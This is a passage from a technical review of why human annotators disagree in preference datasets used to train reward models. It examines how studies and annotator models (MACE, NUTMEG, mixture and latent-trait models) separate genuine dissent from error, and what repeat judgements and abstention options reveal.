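Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes of disagreement, based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each. They could assign several causes to a pair, and their full sets of causes for each pair matched moderately well (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

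| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
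| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement results from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response takes 356 words to discuss what to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

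The table doesn't give a rate of annotator error, though, because its "errors" are faults in the responses. Zhang and colleagues use the same category whether an annotator overlooked a false statement, which is a mistake, or noticed it and considered it minor, which isn't. None of the ten causes covers an annotator who misclicked or didn't read the responses. If someone misclicks on the necklace pair, a coder will still see a large difference in length and can attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

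To rule this out, the researchers would need to know how often such differences occur on pairs where annotators agree, but they coded only diverging pairs. Slips also add up when four people judge each pair. If everyone preferred the same response on every pair but each slipped 5% of the time, at least one of the four would disagree with the others on about 19% of pairs, almost half of MultiPref's 39%.

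The study is better evidence that disagreement often has a plausible reason than that annotators actually disagreed for that reason. People do differ over how long an answer should be and when a model should refuse, so it would be surprising if these differences explained little of the disagreement. But confirming why a particular annotator disagreed requires evidence from the annotators themselves.

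### How do reward models score the divided pairs?

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. One type of model predicts each response's helpfulness score. When trained on HelpSteer2's merged labels, it gave the following average gaps between the two responses' scores.

| Type of HelpSteer2 pair | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
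| Annotators agree on a winner | 1.57 |
| Annotators diverge | 1.22 |
| Annotators have strong, opposite preferences | 1.34 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap on the most divided pairs is 85% of the gap on pairs where people agree. It is also larger than the average gap across all diverging pairs, so the model was less cautious where annotators felt more strongly.

Bradley-Terry models were confident even about pairs that most annotators had called ties. One trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured response an average 66% chance of being preferred on ties, compared with 79% on pairs with an agreed winner. For Skywork, a public 27-billion-parameter reward model, the figures were 76% and 84%. Training the MultiPref model on every annotator's label instead of the majority label lowered its figures to 58% and 67%. Zhang and colleagues found that even models trained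 on all the labels scored pairs on which annotators disagreed much like pairs on which they agreed.

A reward model has to generalise from other pairs, so if annotators usually prefer the more detailed response, the model may predict that preference just as confidently on pairs where annotators are split.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Looking for the reasons behind a disagreement assumes that annotators had reasons, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. The paper draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. When someone has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, the answer is called a non-attitude.

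They distinguish non-attitudes, which contain no information about what the person cares about, from constructed preferences, which contain some but are put together on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one annotator rated the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the next time. Non-attitudes aren't dissent, but they aren't quite errors either, because the annotator has no better answer to give.

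To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar material. They used PRISM, in which people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

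The overall rate for PRISM is less clear. It is 20% in the main results (683 pairs) but 55% in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold (about 44,000 pairs).

Some people in PRISM also rated an identical exchange with the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases in which the scores differed by 15 points or more. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement problems such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help.

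These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. The classification also depends heavily on whether the coder thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

The PluriHarms researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words, and 17% of annotators' ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average ratings of the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so some annotators may have seen a difference in substance that the researchers did not.

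### Would removing inconsistent annotators remove dissenters?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect majority decisions. They had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random.

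The ratio is near 0 when the person gives similar ratings to all prompts on a theme, and near 1 when their ratings vary as much within the theme as across all prompts.

The researchers kept the more consistent half of annotators, those with below-median ratios, and repeatedly drew five of them to judge each prompt. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that this flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts compared with drawing from all annotators. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The 11 flips suggest that some changes come from using a smaller pool of annotators, whether or not they are consistent.

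The ratios varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators to remove, and most were below 1. Age, politics, education and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. In the researchers' statistical model for PluriHarms, stable differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the variance left unexplained by those traits, while differences between harm themes account for about half. Excluding people is therefore poorly targeted, because the problem depends more on the topic than on the annotator.

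The filter could also remove careful dissenters, because the ratio compares ratings of different prompts instead of repeated ratings of the same one. Suppose annotator A judges prompts by topic, giving 90 to everything about self-harm or weapons and 10 to everything about privacy or finance. Annotator B judges by purpose, giving 90 to any request for help causing harm and 10 to any question about preventing it. If half the prompts are about self-harm or weapons, and each topic has equal numbers of requests for help causing harm and questions about preventing it, both annotators give 90 to half the prompts and 10 to the other half.

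A's ratio is 0, while B's is about 1, as it would be if B had answered at random. The filter keeps A and drops B, although B follows a clear principle and would give the same ratings next week. In their own analysis of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues say that a question about self-injury should get a lower harm rating if the user explains that they want to avoid the risks. An annotator who follows that advice will give more varied ratings within the theme.

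The filter also makes the results stricter. Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a permissive bias in unstable judgements. But the same correlation would appear if permissive annotators paid more attention to a request's purpose than strict ones did. The filter would then remove a point of view. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

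### The same people in a different format

If disagreement came mainly from stable dissent, the same items should remain in dispute when the question changes form. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 items from Anthropic's preference data. Two of 33 graduate students judged each item. At different times, the same students rated each response from 1 to 5 and chose the better of the two responses, saying how much better it was.

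Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. About 10% of ratings and 13% of choices were heavily disputed, with the two students' scores at least three points apart. But the overlap between the two sets of disputed items was only 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (the same items). Their sizes suggest that the overlap would be a little over 0.1 if the sets were unrelated.

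Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the item. But slips could produce much the same result. A student who misclicks on an item in one format probably won't misclick on the same item in the other, so the disputed items would change even if the format had no effect. Repeating one of the formats unchanged would have separated the two explanations.

The students' agreement with themselves also suggests that much of the disagreement between them may come from variation within each student. When the researchers converted ratings into choices, these matched the same student's direct choices on 60% of items, hardly more than the 59% agreement between two students choosing directly. Part of the mismatch comes from equal ratings, which count as no preference. If we count only answers that favour opposite responses, students contradicted themselves on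 12% of items and each other on 19%. However, the change of format could also change what a careful person has in mind.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reported a different result for judgements of image aesthetics. Annotators agreed more when they chose between images (kappa of 0.37) than when the researchers derived choices from the annotators' ratings (0.31).

Dsouza and Kovatchev replaced human annotators with pairs of language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The overlap between the items the models disagreed on and the items people disagreed on was below 0.07. This is a reason not to use disagreement between such models to identify contested preference pairs, but it doesn't show whether a different group of people would disagree on different items.

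### Two groups of people, one set of pairs

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares crowd workers with screened experts in MultiPref, where two of each annotate every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

If annotators slipped independently 5% of the time, the two groups would oppose each other on only about 0.6% of the pairs where each group agrees internally, ignoring ties, because both people in one group would have to slip on the same pair. Everyone would need an error rate of about 18% to produce the 9.2% in Jha's data. Either annotators make far more mistakes than a 5% slip rate implies, or the two groups differ in some lasting way. Jha's data aren't enough to tell which, and a lasting difference needn't be one of values, since experts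 may notice false statements that crowd workers miss.

Jha also examined MT-Bench, the source of the 19–37% range. On 246 comparisons, the benchmark's creators were unanimous and so were the experts they recruited, but the two groups picked opposite winners on 8.5% of them. If developers treat expert preferences as the ground truth, as Gao and colleagues suggest, the error rate will depend on which experts they ask.

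The choice of group did not affect the ranking of the six models in either dataset, because opposite changes largely cancelled out. A developer who only wants to rank a few models might reasonably ignore the problem, but one training a reward model has less reason to, because reward models learn from the individual labels.

Annotators can also make the same errors. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used comparisons in which one output was better than the other. Annotators chose the better output 66.9% of the time and agreed with each other 66.2% of the time. If their other choices had been independent errors, equally likely on every comparison, they would have agreed only about 56% of the time. Annotators therefore tended to choose the supposedly worse output on the same comparisons. The same superficial feature may have misled them, or the supposedly worse output may sometimes have been better for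 their purposes.

### Subtracting people's disagreement with themselves

Saravanan and colleagues show how to separate lasting differences between people from variation within them. For a given pair of responses,

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2,

where τ is persistent disagreement. In both the split world and the noise world, two people disagree about P and Q 35% of the time. A person asked twice gives different answers 9.5% of the time in the split world, leaving a difference of 26 points. In the noise world that person changes their answer 35% of the time, and the difference is zero.

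The rates at which annotators disagree with themselves and with each other have to come from the same people and the same material. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time, a self-disagreement rate of 32%, counting changes to or from a tie. InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other 27% of the time, but their prompts and instructions were different from those in the retest. Combining the two figures would give a negative amount of persistent disagreement, which is impossible.

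## Which models of annotators can keep dissent and error apart?

Comparing how often annotators disagree with themselves and with each other can show how much of the disagreement on a pair is persistent, but not which labels are dissent. To classify individual labels, a developer needs a model that represents both dissent and error. Each of the following approaches makes a different assumption about how dissent appears in the data.

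| Approach | What counts as dissent | What counts as error | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct label per group | A group's label differs from another group's | An annotator departs from their own group's label | Each annotator's group |
| Groups inferred from choices | Several annotators share an unusual pattern of choices | A choice doesn't fit the annotator's group | Who gave each label, or the exact formula people follow |
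| A shared ranking with personal deviations | One person consistently departs from the ranking | Position bias and random noise | Who gave each label, with many labels per person |
| A spread of rewards for each response | Not separated from error | Not separated from dissent | Only the labels |

### One correct label per group

NUTMEG, a model for cleaning up labels, extends the older Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE) model by replacing the single correct label per item with a separate one for each group of annotators.

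*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) presents a model for detecting online workers who give quick, careless answers to maximise their pay. MACE assumes that every item has one true label and that each annotator has a competence, θ, which is the probability that they try on any given item. An annotator who tries always records the true label. Otherwise the annotator "spams", choosing a label by a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always picking the first option. Hovy and colleagues concede that workers who try are sometimes wrong, but assuming they are always right keeps the model simple enough to fit without an answer key.

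MACE works well for its intended purpose of estimating how competent each worker is. On three language tasks with expert answers, its estimates correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or higher, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a simpler measure, how often each worker agreed with the others.

But the model has no place for an annotator who tries and disagrees. In the earlier dataset where 30% of pairs are contested, a careful minority annotator matches the majority's view on 68% of pairs. If spamming amounts to tossing a coin, MACE fits this with a θ of 0.36, because 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. It therefore estimates that this annotator wasn't trying on 64% of the pairs. (MACE is still gentler on dissenters than Dawid-Skene estimation, because θ cannot be negative and a vote for Q therefore never becomes evidence for P.)

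Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep this account of spamming but place each annotator in a group, such as an age bracket. Their model assumes that labels arise in three steps:

1. Each group has its own true label for each item, and every possible label is equally likely in advance.
2. On each item, an annotator tries with probability θ and spams otherwise.
3. An annotator who tries records their own group's label, and one who spams follows a personal habit.

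Suppose three majority annotators choose P, two minority annotators choose Q, and each annotator is 95% accurate about their own group's label. MACE allows only one correct label, either P or Q. NUTMEG estimates the minority's label from the two minority votes alone, which gives a 99.7% probability that it is Q. The votes for Q then count as evidence that these two annotators are competent.

In NUTMEG, the groups' true labels are independent of each other, so fitting it is equivalent to fitting MACE to each group separately. This protects dissenters, but it also means that the majority's labels can't help identify a minority annotator's mistake. If only one minority annotator judges a pair and misclicks, NUTMEG outputs the misclick as the minority's probable view.

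### Tests with simulated groups

Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with five labels each. On some items, which they called divisive, the two groups had different true labels. They varied the share of divisive items from 0% to 100% and the average rate of spamming from 0% to 25%. Majority voting, Dawid-Skene estimation, MACE and two related methods all recovered the majority's labels well, but became less accurate for the minority as the share of divisive items grew. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels of both groups.

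The other methods could not pass this test, because a method that returns one label per item must be wrong for one of the groups whenever they differ. Comparing the methods' competence estimates is more informative. NUTMEG's estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE's. A developer who used MACE rather than NUTMEG to decide whom to rehire would therefore make more mistakes about who had been careful.

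The simulation also matched NUTMEG's assumptions exactly. The model was given each annotator's group, everyone in a group had the same opinion, and all errors were random. NUTMEG still overestimated disagreement when divisive items were rare, probably because with five labels per item and a 20% minority, 41% of items have exactly one minority annotator, whose errors look like the group's opinion.

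A second simulation varied the size of the minority. The next table shows how often NUTMEG recovered the minority's true label when the groups disagreed on 20% of items and annotators spammed 10% of the time.

| Minority's share of annotators | 3 labels per item | 5 labels | 9 labels | 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 89% |
| 20% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
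| 50% | 91% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

A group that makes up 30% of annotators needs five labels per item for 92% accuracy, while a 10% group would need more than 15. The main problem for small groups is that many items have no label from them. With three labels per item, a 10% group has no label on 73% of items. NUTMEG fills these gaps using similar items that the group did label, but this seems to have helped little. Its accuracy in this case was 62%, the same as guessing on the missing items and being 95% accurate on the rest.

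A developer who assumed that the minority always agrees with the majority would be right on about 80% of items in this simulation, because the groups differ on only 20%. NUTMEG doesn't reach that accuracy for a 10% minority until each item has about nine labels. But the assumption is wrong on every item where the groups differ, so it can't help a developer find dissent.

### Are demographic groups the right groups?

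Dissent doesn't always follow demographic lines. Suppose half the annotators are women and half are men, and 30% of the women and 10% of the men prefer the blunt reply Q. Overall, 20% of annotators prefer Q, as in the split world. If a developer gives NUTMEG each annotator's gender, NUTMEG will estimate that P is the correct label for each gender and treat every considered vote for Q as spam. MACE would do the same. Yet women choose Q more than twice as often as men (32% against 14%, counting slips).

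Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on POPQUORN, a dataset in which annotators of known age, gender, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. They converted the ratings to yes-or-no labels and used NUTMEG to estimate each group's labels. They then trained classifiers with a separate output for each group and measured how closely the predictions matched the labels of annotators left out of the training data.

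For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels when the groups were based on age, gender or education, but not race. For offensiveness, no methods differed significantly.

The politeness result is encouraging but hard to attribute to better spam detection, because the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels could make different predictions for different groups, while those trained on majority votes or MACE's labels made the same prediction for every group. A simple majority vote within each group might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test it.

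They explain the offensiveness result by saying that disagreement in that data probably doesn't follow demographic groups. Some texts were ambiguous because they might have been sarcastic. Others were compliments that contained swearing, which some people find offensive and others don't, whatever their age or gender. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens report that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of toxic language, but that demographics don't consistently explain disagreement over sentiment or word similarity. The survey also cites evidence that moral values affect judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does.

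Researchers may exclude the smallest groups before the analysis starts. Ivey and colleagues removed any group that had supplied 5% or less of the annotations, because it would have provided too little data to train the classifiers. This was reasonable for their experiment, but their real-data test therefore did not cover the groups most likely to be outvoted under majority voting.

### Groups inferred from what people choose

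A developer can group annotators by their choices instead of their demographics. To do this, a mixture model assumes that each annotator belongs to one of several hidden groups, and estimates each group's preferences and each annotator's membership.

When the data record who gave each label, a mixture model can sort individual labels into dissent and error. On pairs like P and Q in the split world, a single label for Q has an 83% chance of being dissent (190 out of 230). If the same person also chose the blunt reply on a second pair, the chance rises to 99%. If they chose the warm reply, it falls to 20%. Ten such pairs can bring the chance close to 0% or 100%, so the model can keep the 190 considered labels and discount the 40 slips. This assumes that the same people prefer bluntness on all ten pairs.

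More surprisingly, a mixture can sometimes work without any record of who gave each label. Dumoulin and colleagues did this with their two coffee drinkers, whose pooled choices had led an ordinary model to make lukewarm coffee. The researchers combined two copies of the model, added a little random noise so the copies would not stay identical, and trained them to predict the pooled choices. One copy learned to make iced coffee and the other hot.

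The extra information came from assuming that each drinker's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which reward gaps add up. Pooled choices usually break this rule, and the mixture model accounts for that by fitting two sets of scores that each obey it.

This explanation is reliable only if the formula is correct. The earlier vote shares for P, M and Q, for example, fit either two opposed groups or one group with 20% of its labels flipped. A mixture model without a term for flipped labels will produce two groups in both cases.

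The coffee drinkers' preferences were not exact opposites, so a single flip rate would not explain their choices, but an error model with a different flip rate for each pair could. Dumoulin and colleagues also had to set the number of groups in the mixture model to two. The same approach failed on language models that preferred short or long sentences, and they describe finding groups of annotators whose identities are unknown as an open problem.

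### Different standards on the same scale

Latent-trait models come from educational testing, where they estimate students' abilities from their answers. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) used one to study judgements of racism. Ten annotators labelled the same 3,000 social media comments about immigration as racist or not. They disagreed widely, with one calling 379 comments racist and another 1,575.

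The model gives each comment a severity score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability that an annotator calls it racist is

Φ(λ × severity − γ),

where Φ is the normal curve's version of σ. The discrimination, λ, measures how closely the annotator's labels follow the severity scale, and the threshold, γ, measures how severe a comment has to be before they call it racist. The model also sorts annotators into groups with separate severity scales, and infers the number of groups from the data.

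The latent-trait model gives each annotator a threshold, so annotators can have different standards without being wrong. For example, annotators 1 and 9 ended up in the same group, with thresholds of 2.03 and −0.09. On a comment of average severity, annotator 1 has a 2% chance of saying "racist" and annotator 9 a 54% chance. Dawid-Skene estimation would attribute this difference to error by at least one of them, whereas the latent-trait model attributes it to different cut-offs on the same scale.

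Cucco and colleagues found two groups, of six and four annotators, whose severity scores correlated at 0.60. The groups differed most on comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility. All ten annotators had similar social backgrounds, so demographic labels would probably not have revealed the split.

In principle, the discrimination parameter λ could also expose carelessness, because it would be near zero for someone who labelled at random. The lowest value among the ten annotators was 1.20, so none of them seems to have done that. But the model has no term for occasional lapses, so it treats every judgement as genuine. Cucco and colleagues suggest adding two limits to the formula, so that an annotator always has some chance of calling a harmless comment racist and some chance of missing a clearly racist one.

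Their data were also unusually complete. Every annotator labelled all 3,000 comments, so the model could compare any two annotators on the full set, which is impossible when most pairs of responses have only one label.

### When colluders look like a minority

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) look for groups of annotators using the covariance matrix of their votes, a table of how strongly each pair's votes go together. Their method, designed for training simulated robots from a crowd's preferences, gives each annotator a weight so that the products of pairs' weights match the table's entries as closely as possible. These weights are the matrix's leading eigenvector. Each vote then counts in proportion to the annotator's weight.

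If annotators make independent errors, a single set of weights is enough to reproduce the table. It is not enough when there is a group of dissenters, because they vote together more often than their weights predict. Suppose 100 annotators judge every pair in the 30% dataset, and 20 of them are in the minority. A minority annotator gets half the weight of a majority annotator. Multiplying two minority annotators' weights predicts a covariance of about 0.2, but the actual figure is 0.81, the same as for two majority annotators. The developer can tell from such a large excess that the 20 annotators have something in common.

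Chhan and colleagues assume that most of the crowd shares one idea of good behaviour, and their method still returns a single label for each pair. In their simulations, with crowds of 7 to 15 annotators, it usually beat majority voting when annotators' error rates varied a lot. They call their evidence that it can find minority viewpoints a proof of concept.

The mathematics comes from earlier work on "cartels", small groups that try to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefine a cartel as any minority that consistently gives different feedback, for example because its members have different goals. The calculation is the same under either definition, so it cannot distinguish a group that is trying to distort the result from one that has different goals.

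Every model that infers groups from choices can treat manipulation or a shared mistake as dissent. If a company secretly controlled 20 of the 100 accounts and had them all vote for replies that recommend its products, a mixture model could give them their own group and reward function. It could do the same for 20 honest annotators who had misread the guideline in the same way. A noise model that discounted either set of votes would give a better result, but it would also discount the votes of 20 dissenters. Telling the three cases apart requires evidence about the annotators, such as where the accounts come from or why the annotators chose as they did.

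### A shared ranking with personal deviations

Groups are unnecessary if the model can describe each person's departure from the common view directly. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, do this by extending HodgeRank, a method that fits one ranking to many comparisons. For an annotator who sees A on the left and B on the right, their model is

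y = [s(A) + d(A)] − [s(B) + d(B)] + b + noise.

Here y is 1 if the annotator picks A and −1 if they pick B. The scores s are the same for everyone. The deviations d are this annotator's personal adjustments, and b is their bias towards the left-hand side. The noise covers random errors.

The model has a separate term for each source of disagreement, so it can handle dissenters much better than Dawid-Skene estimation does. In the split world, a minority annotator would have a negative deviation for warm replies such as P and a positive one for blunt replies such as Q. On uncontested pairs, the annotator's deviations would be zero and their votes would count in full, because the model has no reliability score to lower.

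With so many terms, the model could fit every label as a personal quirk. Xu and colleagues prevent this by assuming that most annotators have no deviation and no position bias. Their algorithm starts from the common ranking and gradually adds personal terms, beginning with the annotators for whom the evidence is strongest. It stops when extra terms no longer improve predictions of held-out comparisons.

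The personal terms reduced prediction error in all three real datasets. Error fell by 22% when annotators judged which of two faces was older, by 37% when they judged the quality of distorted versions of one image, and by 12% when they judged which of two universities was more attractive to attend.

The image results also show that an annotator can deviate from the common ranking without dissenting. Of the ten annotators whose rankings most clearly deviated from it, nine had clicked the same side every time. Someone who always clicks left shows no preference between the images, so the model gives them a flat personal ranking, which is far from the common one. Xu and colleagues traced the behaviour to the website, which had selected the left-hand button by default. A developer can spot these annotators by their large position bias, but would mistake them for dissenters by looking only at their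 deviations.

The questions about which face is older are a useful test because they have correct answers. One annotator's ranking was almost the reverse of the common one. Xu and colleagues call this person "adversarial" and recommend removing them, but the annotator may have misunderstood the question and picked the younger face. Another annotator's ranking also differed greatly from the common one, but this annotator correctly judged a 51-year-old to be older than a 46-year-old, a pair that the common ranking had in the wrong order.

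The university comparisons come closest to a question of preference, but the model identified personal rankings for only seven of the 340 people. Others had large estimated deviations but had made too few comparisons for the algorithm to classify them this way. People made an average of 26 comparisons each, and there were 261 universities. When evidence is scarce, this model treats an annotator as agreeing with everyone else and their unusual choices as noise. NUTMEG does the opposite, treating a group's only label on an item as the group's probable view.

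The model estimates a deviation for each item, which works when 94 people compare the same 30 faces thousands of times. In the preference data used for language models, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so the model would have to estimate deviations for features such as length or bluntness instead.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning for data with no annotator identities. It predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's values, affects how people judge the response.

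Anonymous comparisons can contain some evidence of this spread. Suppose scores are normally distributed, so one response beats another with probability Φ(difference in average score / combined spread). The next table compares an ordinary response with a divisive one that has the same average score.

| Opponent's average score | Ordinary reply wins (combined spread of 1) | Divisive reply wins (combined spread of 3) |
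|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower | 98% | 75% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points higher | 2% | 25% |

The divisive reply loses more often to weak opponents and wins more often against strong ones. But a reply would produce the same pattern if annotators made more mistakes when judging it, perhaps because it was long and technical. The spread therefore shows where judgements conflict, but not who disagrees or whether anyone made an error.

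The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. On a single pair, a 77% vote share fits a gap of 0.74 with a spread of 1 just as well as a gap of 2.2 with a spread of 3. Which of these the model estimates depends on other comparisons and its formula. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' proof that common training methods cannot reliably recover the variance of the reward gap from anonymous labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method estimates the distribution accurately.

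They propose using the spread to make a language model more cautious. In an earlier example, 90% of annotators gave a reply a score of 1, and the rest found it offensive and gave it −10. If the model had learned this distribution, a developer could rank replies by their fifth percentile, the score that about 95% of annotators would match or exceed. The offensive reply would then score −10 and rank below a reply that everybody scored at 0.5.

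That rule suits judgements about safety better than judgements about style. In the example with three replies to the panicking speaker, four fifths of annotators scored P at 4, M at 2 and Q at 0, and the rest scored P at 0, M at 2 and Q at 4. The fifth percentile is 0 for both P and Q but 2 for M, so the cautious developer would train the model to write M, although no annotator scored it highest.

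## What must be collected from annotators to tell the two apart?

Every annotator model must make assumptions about how dissent appears in the labels. A developer who is still collecting data can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. The simplest way to start is to show some annotators the same pair twice.

### Asking the same person again

Saravanan and colleagues prove, with a little algebra, that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, is half the persistent disagreement, τ.

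Score a label for P as +1 and a label for Q as −1. The product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't, so

chance of disagreement = (1 − average product) / 2.

Labels from two different people are independent, so their average product is μ², where μ is the average preference. If both labels come from one person whose lean is m, the average product is m². Averaging m² over everybody gives μ² + τ, because τ is the variance of the leans. Therefore

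disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = (1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2.

For the warm reply P and the blunt reply Q, the difference is 35.4% − 9.5% = 25.9 percentage points in the split world and zero in the noise world.

Repeats also help with individual labels. In the split world, about 99% of the people who choose Q twice really prefer it.

### Letting people decline to choose

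Two forced choices per person are not enough to distinguish undecided annotators from a mix of minority preferences and errors. If 54% of annotators always prefer P and the rest are undecided and toss a coin, τ is about 0.25. The answers would look the same if 13% of annotators preferred Q and everyone slipped on 13% of pairs. Offering a "no preference" button makes it possible to distinguish the two cases.

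| World | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Press "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 35.4% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Noise | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0% |
| Undecided | 35.4% | 23% | 46% |
| Smaller minority, more slips | 35.4% | 23% | 0% |

The share of people who press the button is α, the probability of having no strict preference. The button can't replace repeats, because nobody presses it in either the split world or the noise world, and the vote stays at 77 to 23 in both.

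Saravanan and colleagues turn the two measurements into a rule. If α is above a chosen threshold, the developer should ask for more information or let the model abstain. Otherwise, the developer should personalise the model if τ is above a second threshold and clean up the labels if τ is below it. With both thresholds at 0.15, as in their simulation, the developer would personalise in the split world, clean up in the noise world and ask for more information in the undecided world. Without the button, the undecided world's τ of 0.25 would lead the developer to personalise for people who prefer Q, although no such people exist.

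Personalising is also the wrong response when a stable misunderstanding causes the persistent disagreement, which neither repeats nor the button can detect.

If annotators have a single button for both "equally good" and "can't compare", the developer can't tell the two groups apart. With separate buttons, the developer can measure how common each answer is. If annotators see the same pair twice and can abstain both times, the developer can also learn whether the same people abstain each time, and whether frequent abstainers lean towards P or Q when they do choose.

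### How many repeats does it take?

Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure of applying the rule correctly to one pair, and the true values of τ and α are at least 0.1 from their thresholds. The bound that Saravanan and colleagues derive requires about 15,300 people to answer twice, plus 61,300 anonymous labels and 960 labels with the button. For a dataset of 40,000 pairs, roughly the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, it requires about 49,000 repeats for every pair, or nearly two billion in total.

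These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and ordinary sampling theory gives much smaller ones. In the noise world, about 350 repeats would estimate τ to within 0.1 if the vote share is already known. If the split world and the noise world were the only possibilities, having 30 people answer twice would identify the right one about 95% of the time. But in the larger public datasets, typically only three to five people judge each pair.

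The developer therefore has to pool repeat judgements across pairs. In the dataset where 30% of pairs are contested, people disagree with each other on 17.3% of comparisons and with themselves on 9.5%, so a little under half of the disagreement is persistent. If everyone slips equally often and nobody is undecided, a self-disagreement rate of 9.5% implies a slip rate of 5%, because 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. rDPO needs this slip rate as its flip rate to remove the slips and keep the minority's preferences. About 830 repeats, each on a different pair, would place the slip rate between 3.9% and 6.1%.

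That seems affordable, and it is probably the most useful thing a developer can get from a retest. The pooled figure doesn't show which pairs are contested, but the developer could calculate separate figures for different kinds of pair, such as those involving refusals or differences in tone.

Estimating μ from n labels and squaring it makes the estimate of τ too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, which matters most for pairs with few labels. With four labels on P and Q, the shortfall is 0.18, a third of the true value in the split world. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected formula, and comparing the two disagreement rates directly also avoids the problem.

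They tested their rule only in the simulation described earlier, where they also gave each pair up to 64 repeats and up to 64 labels with an abstention option. They report that only the combination of anonymous labels, repeats and abstention reliably led to the right action. "Reliably" is a slight overstatement, because the standard error of τ with 64 repeats is about 0.12, and the pairs that needed cleaning up had a true τ only 0.13 below the threshold. The rule would therefore send about one in seven of those pairs for personalisation instead. No experiment has yet shown how well the rule works with real annotators.

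### Memory and learning between repeats

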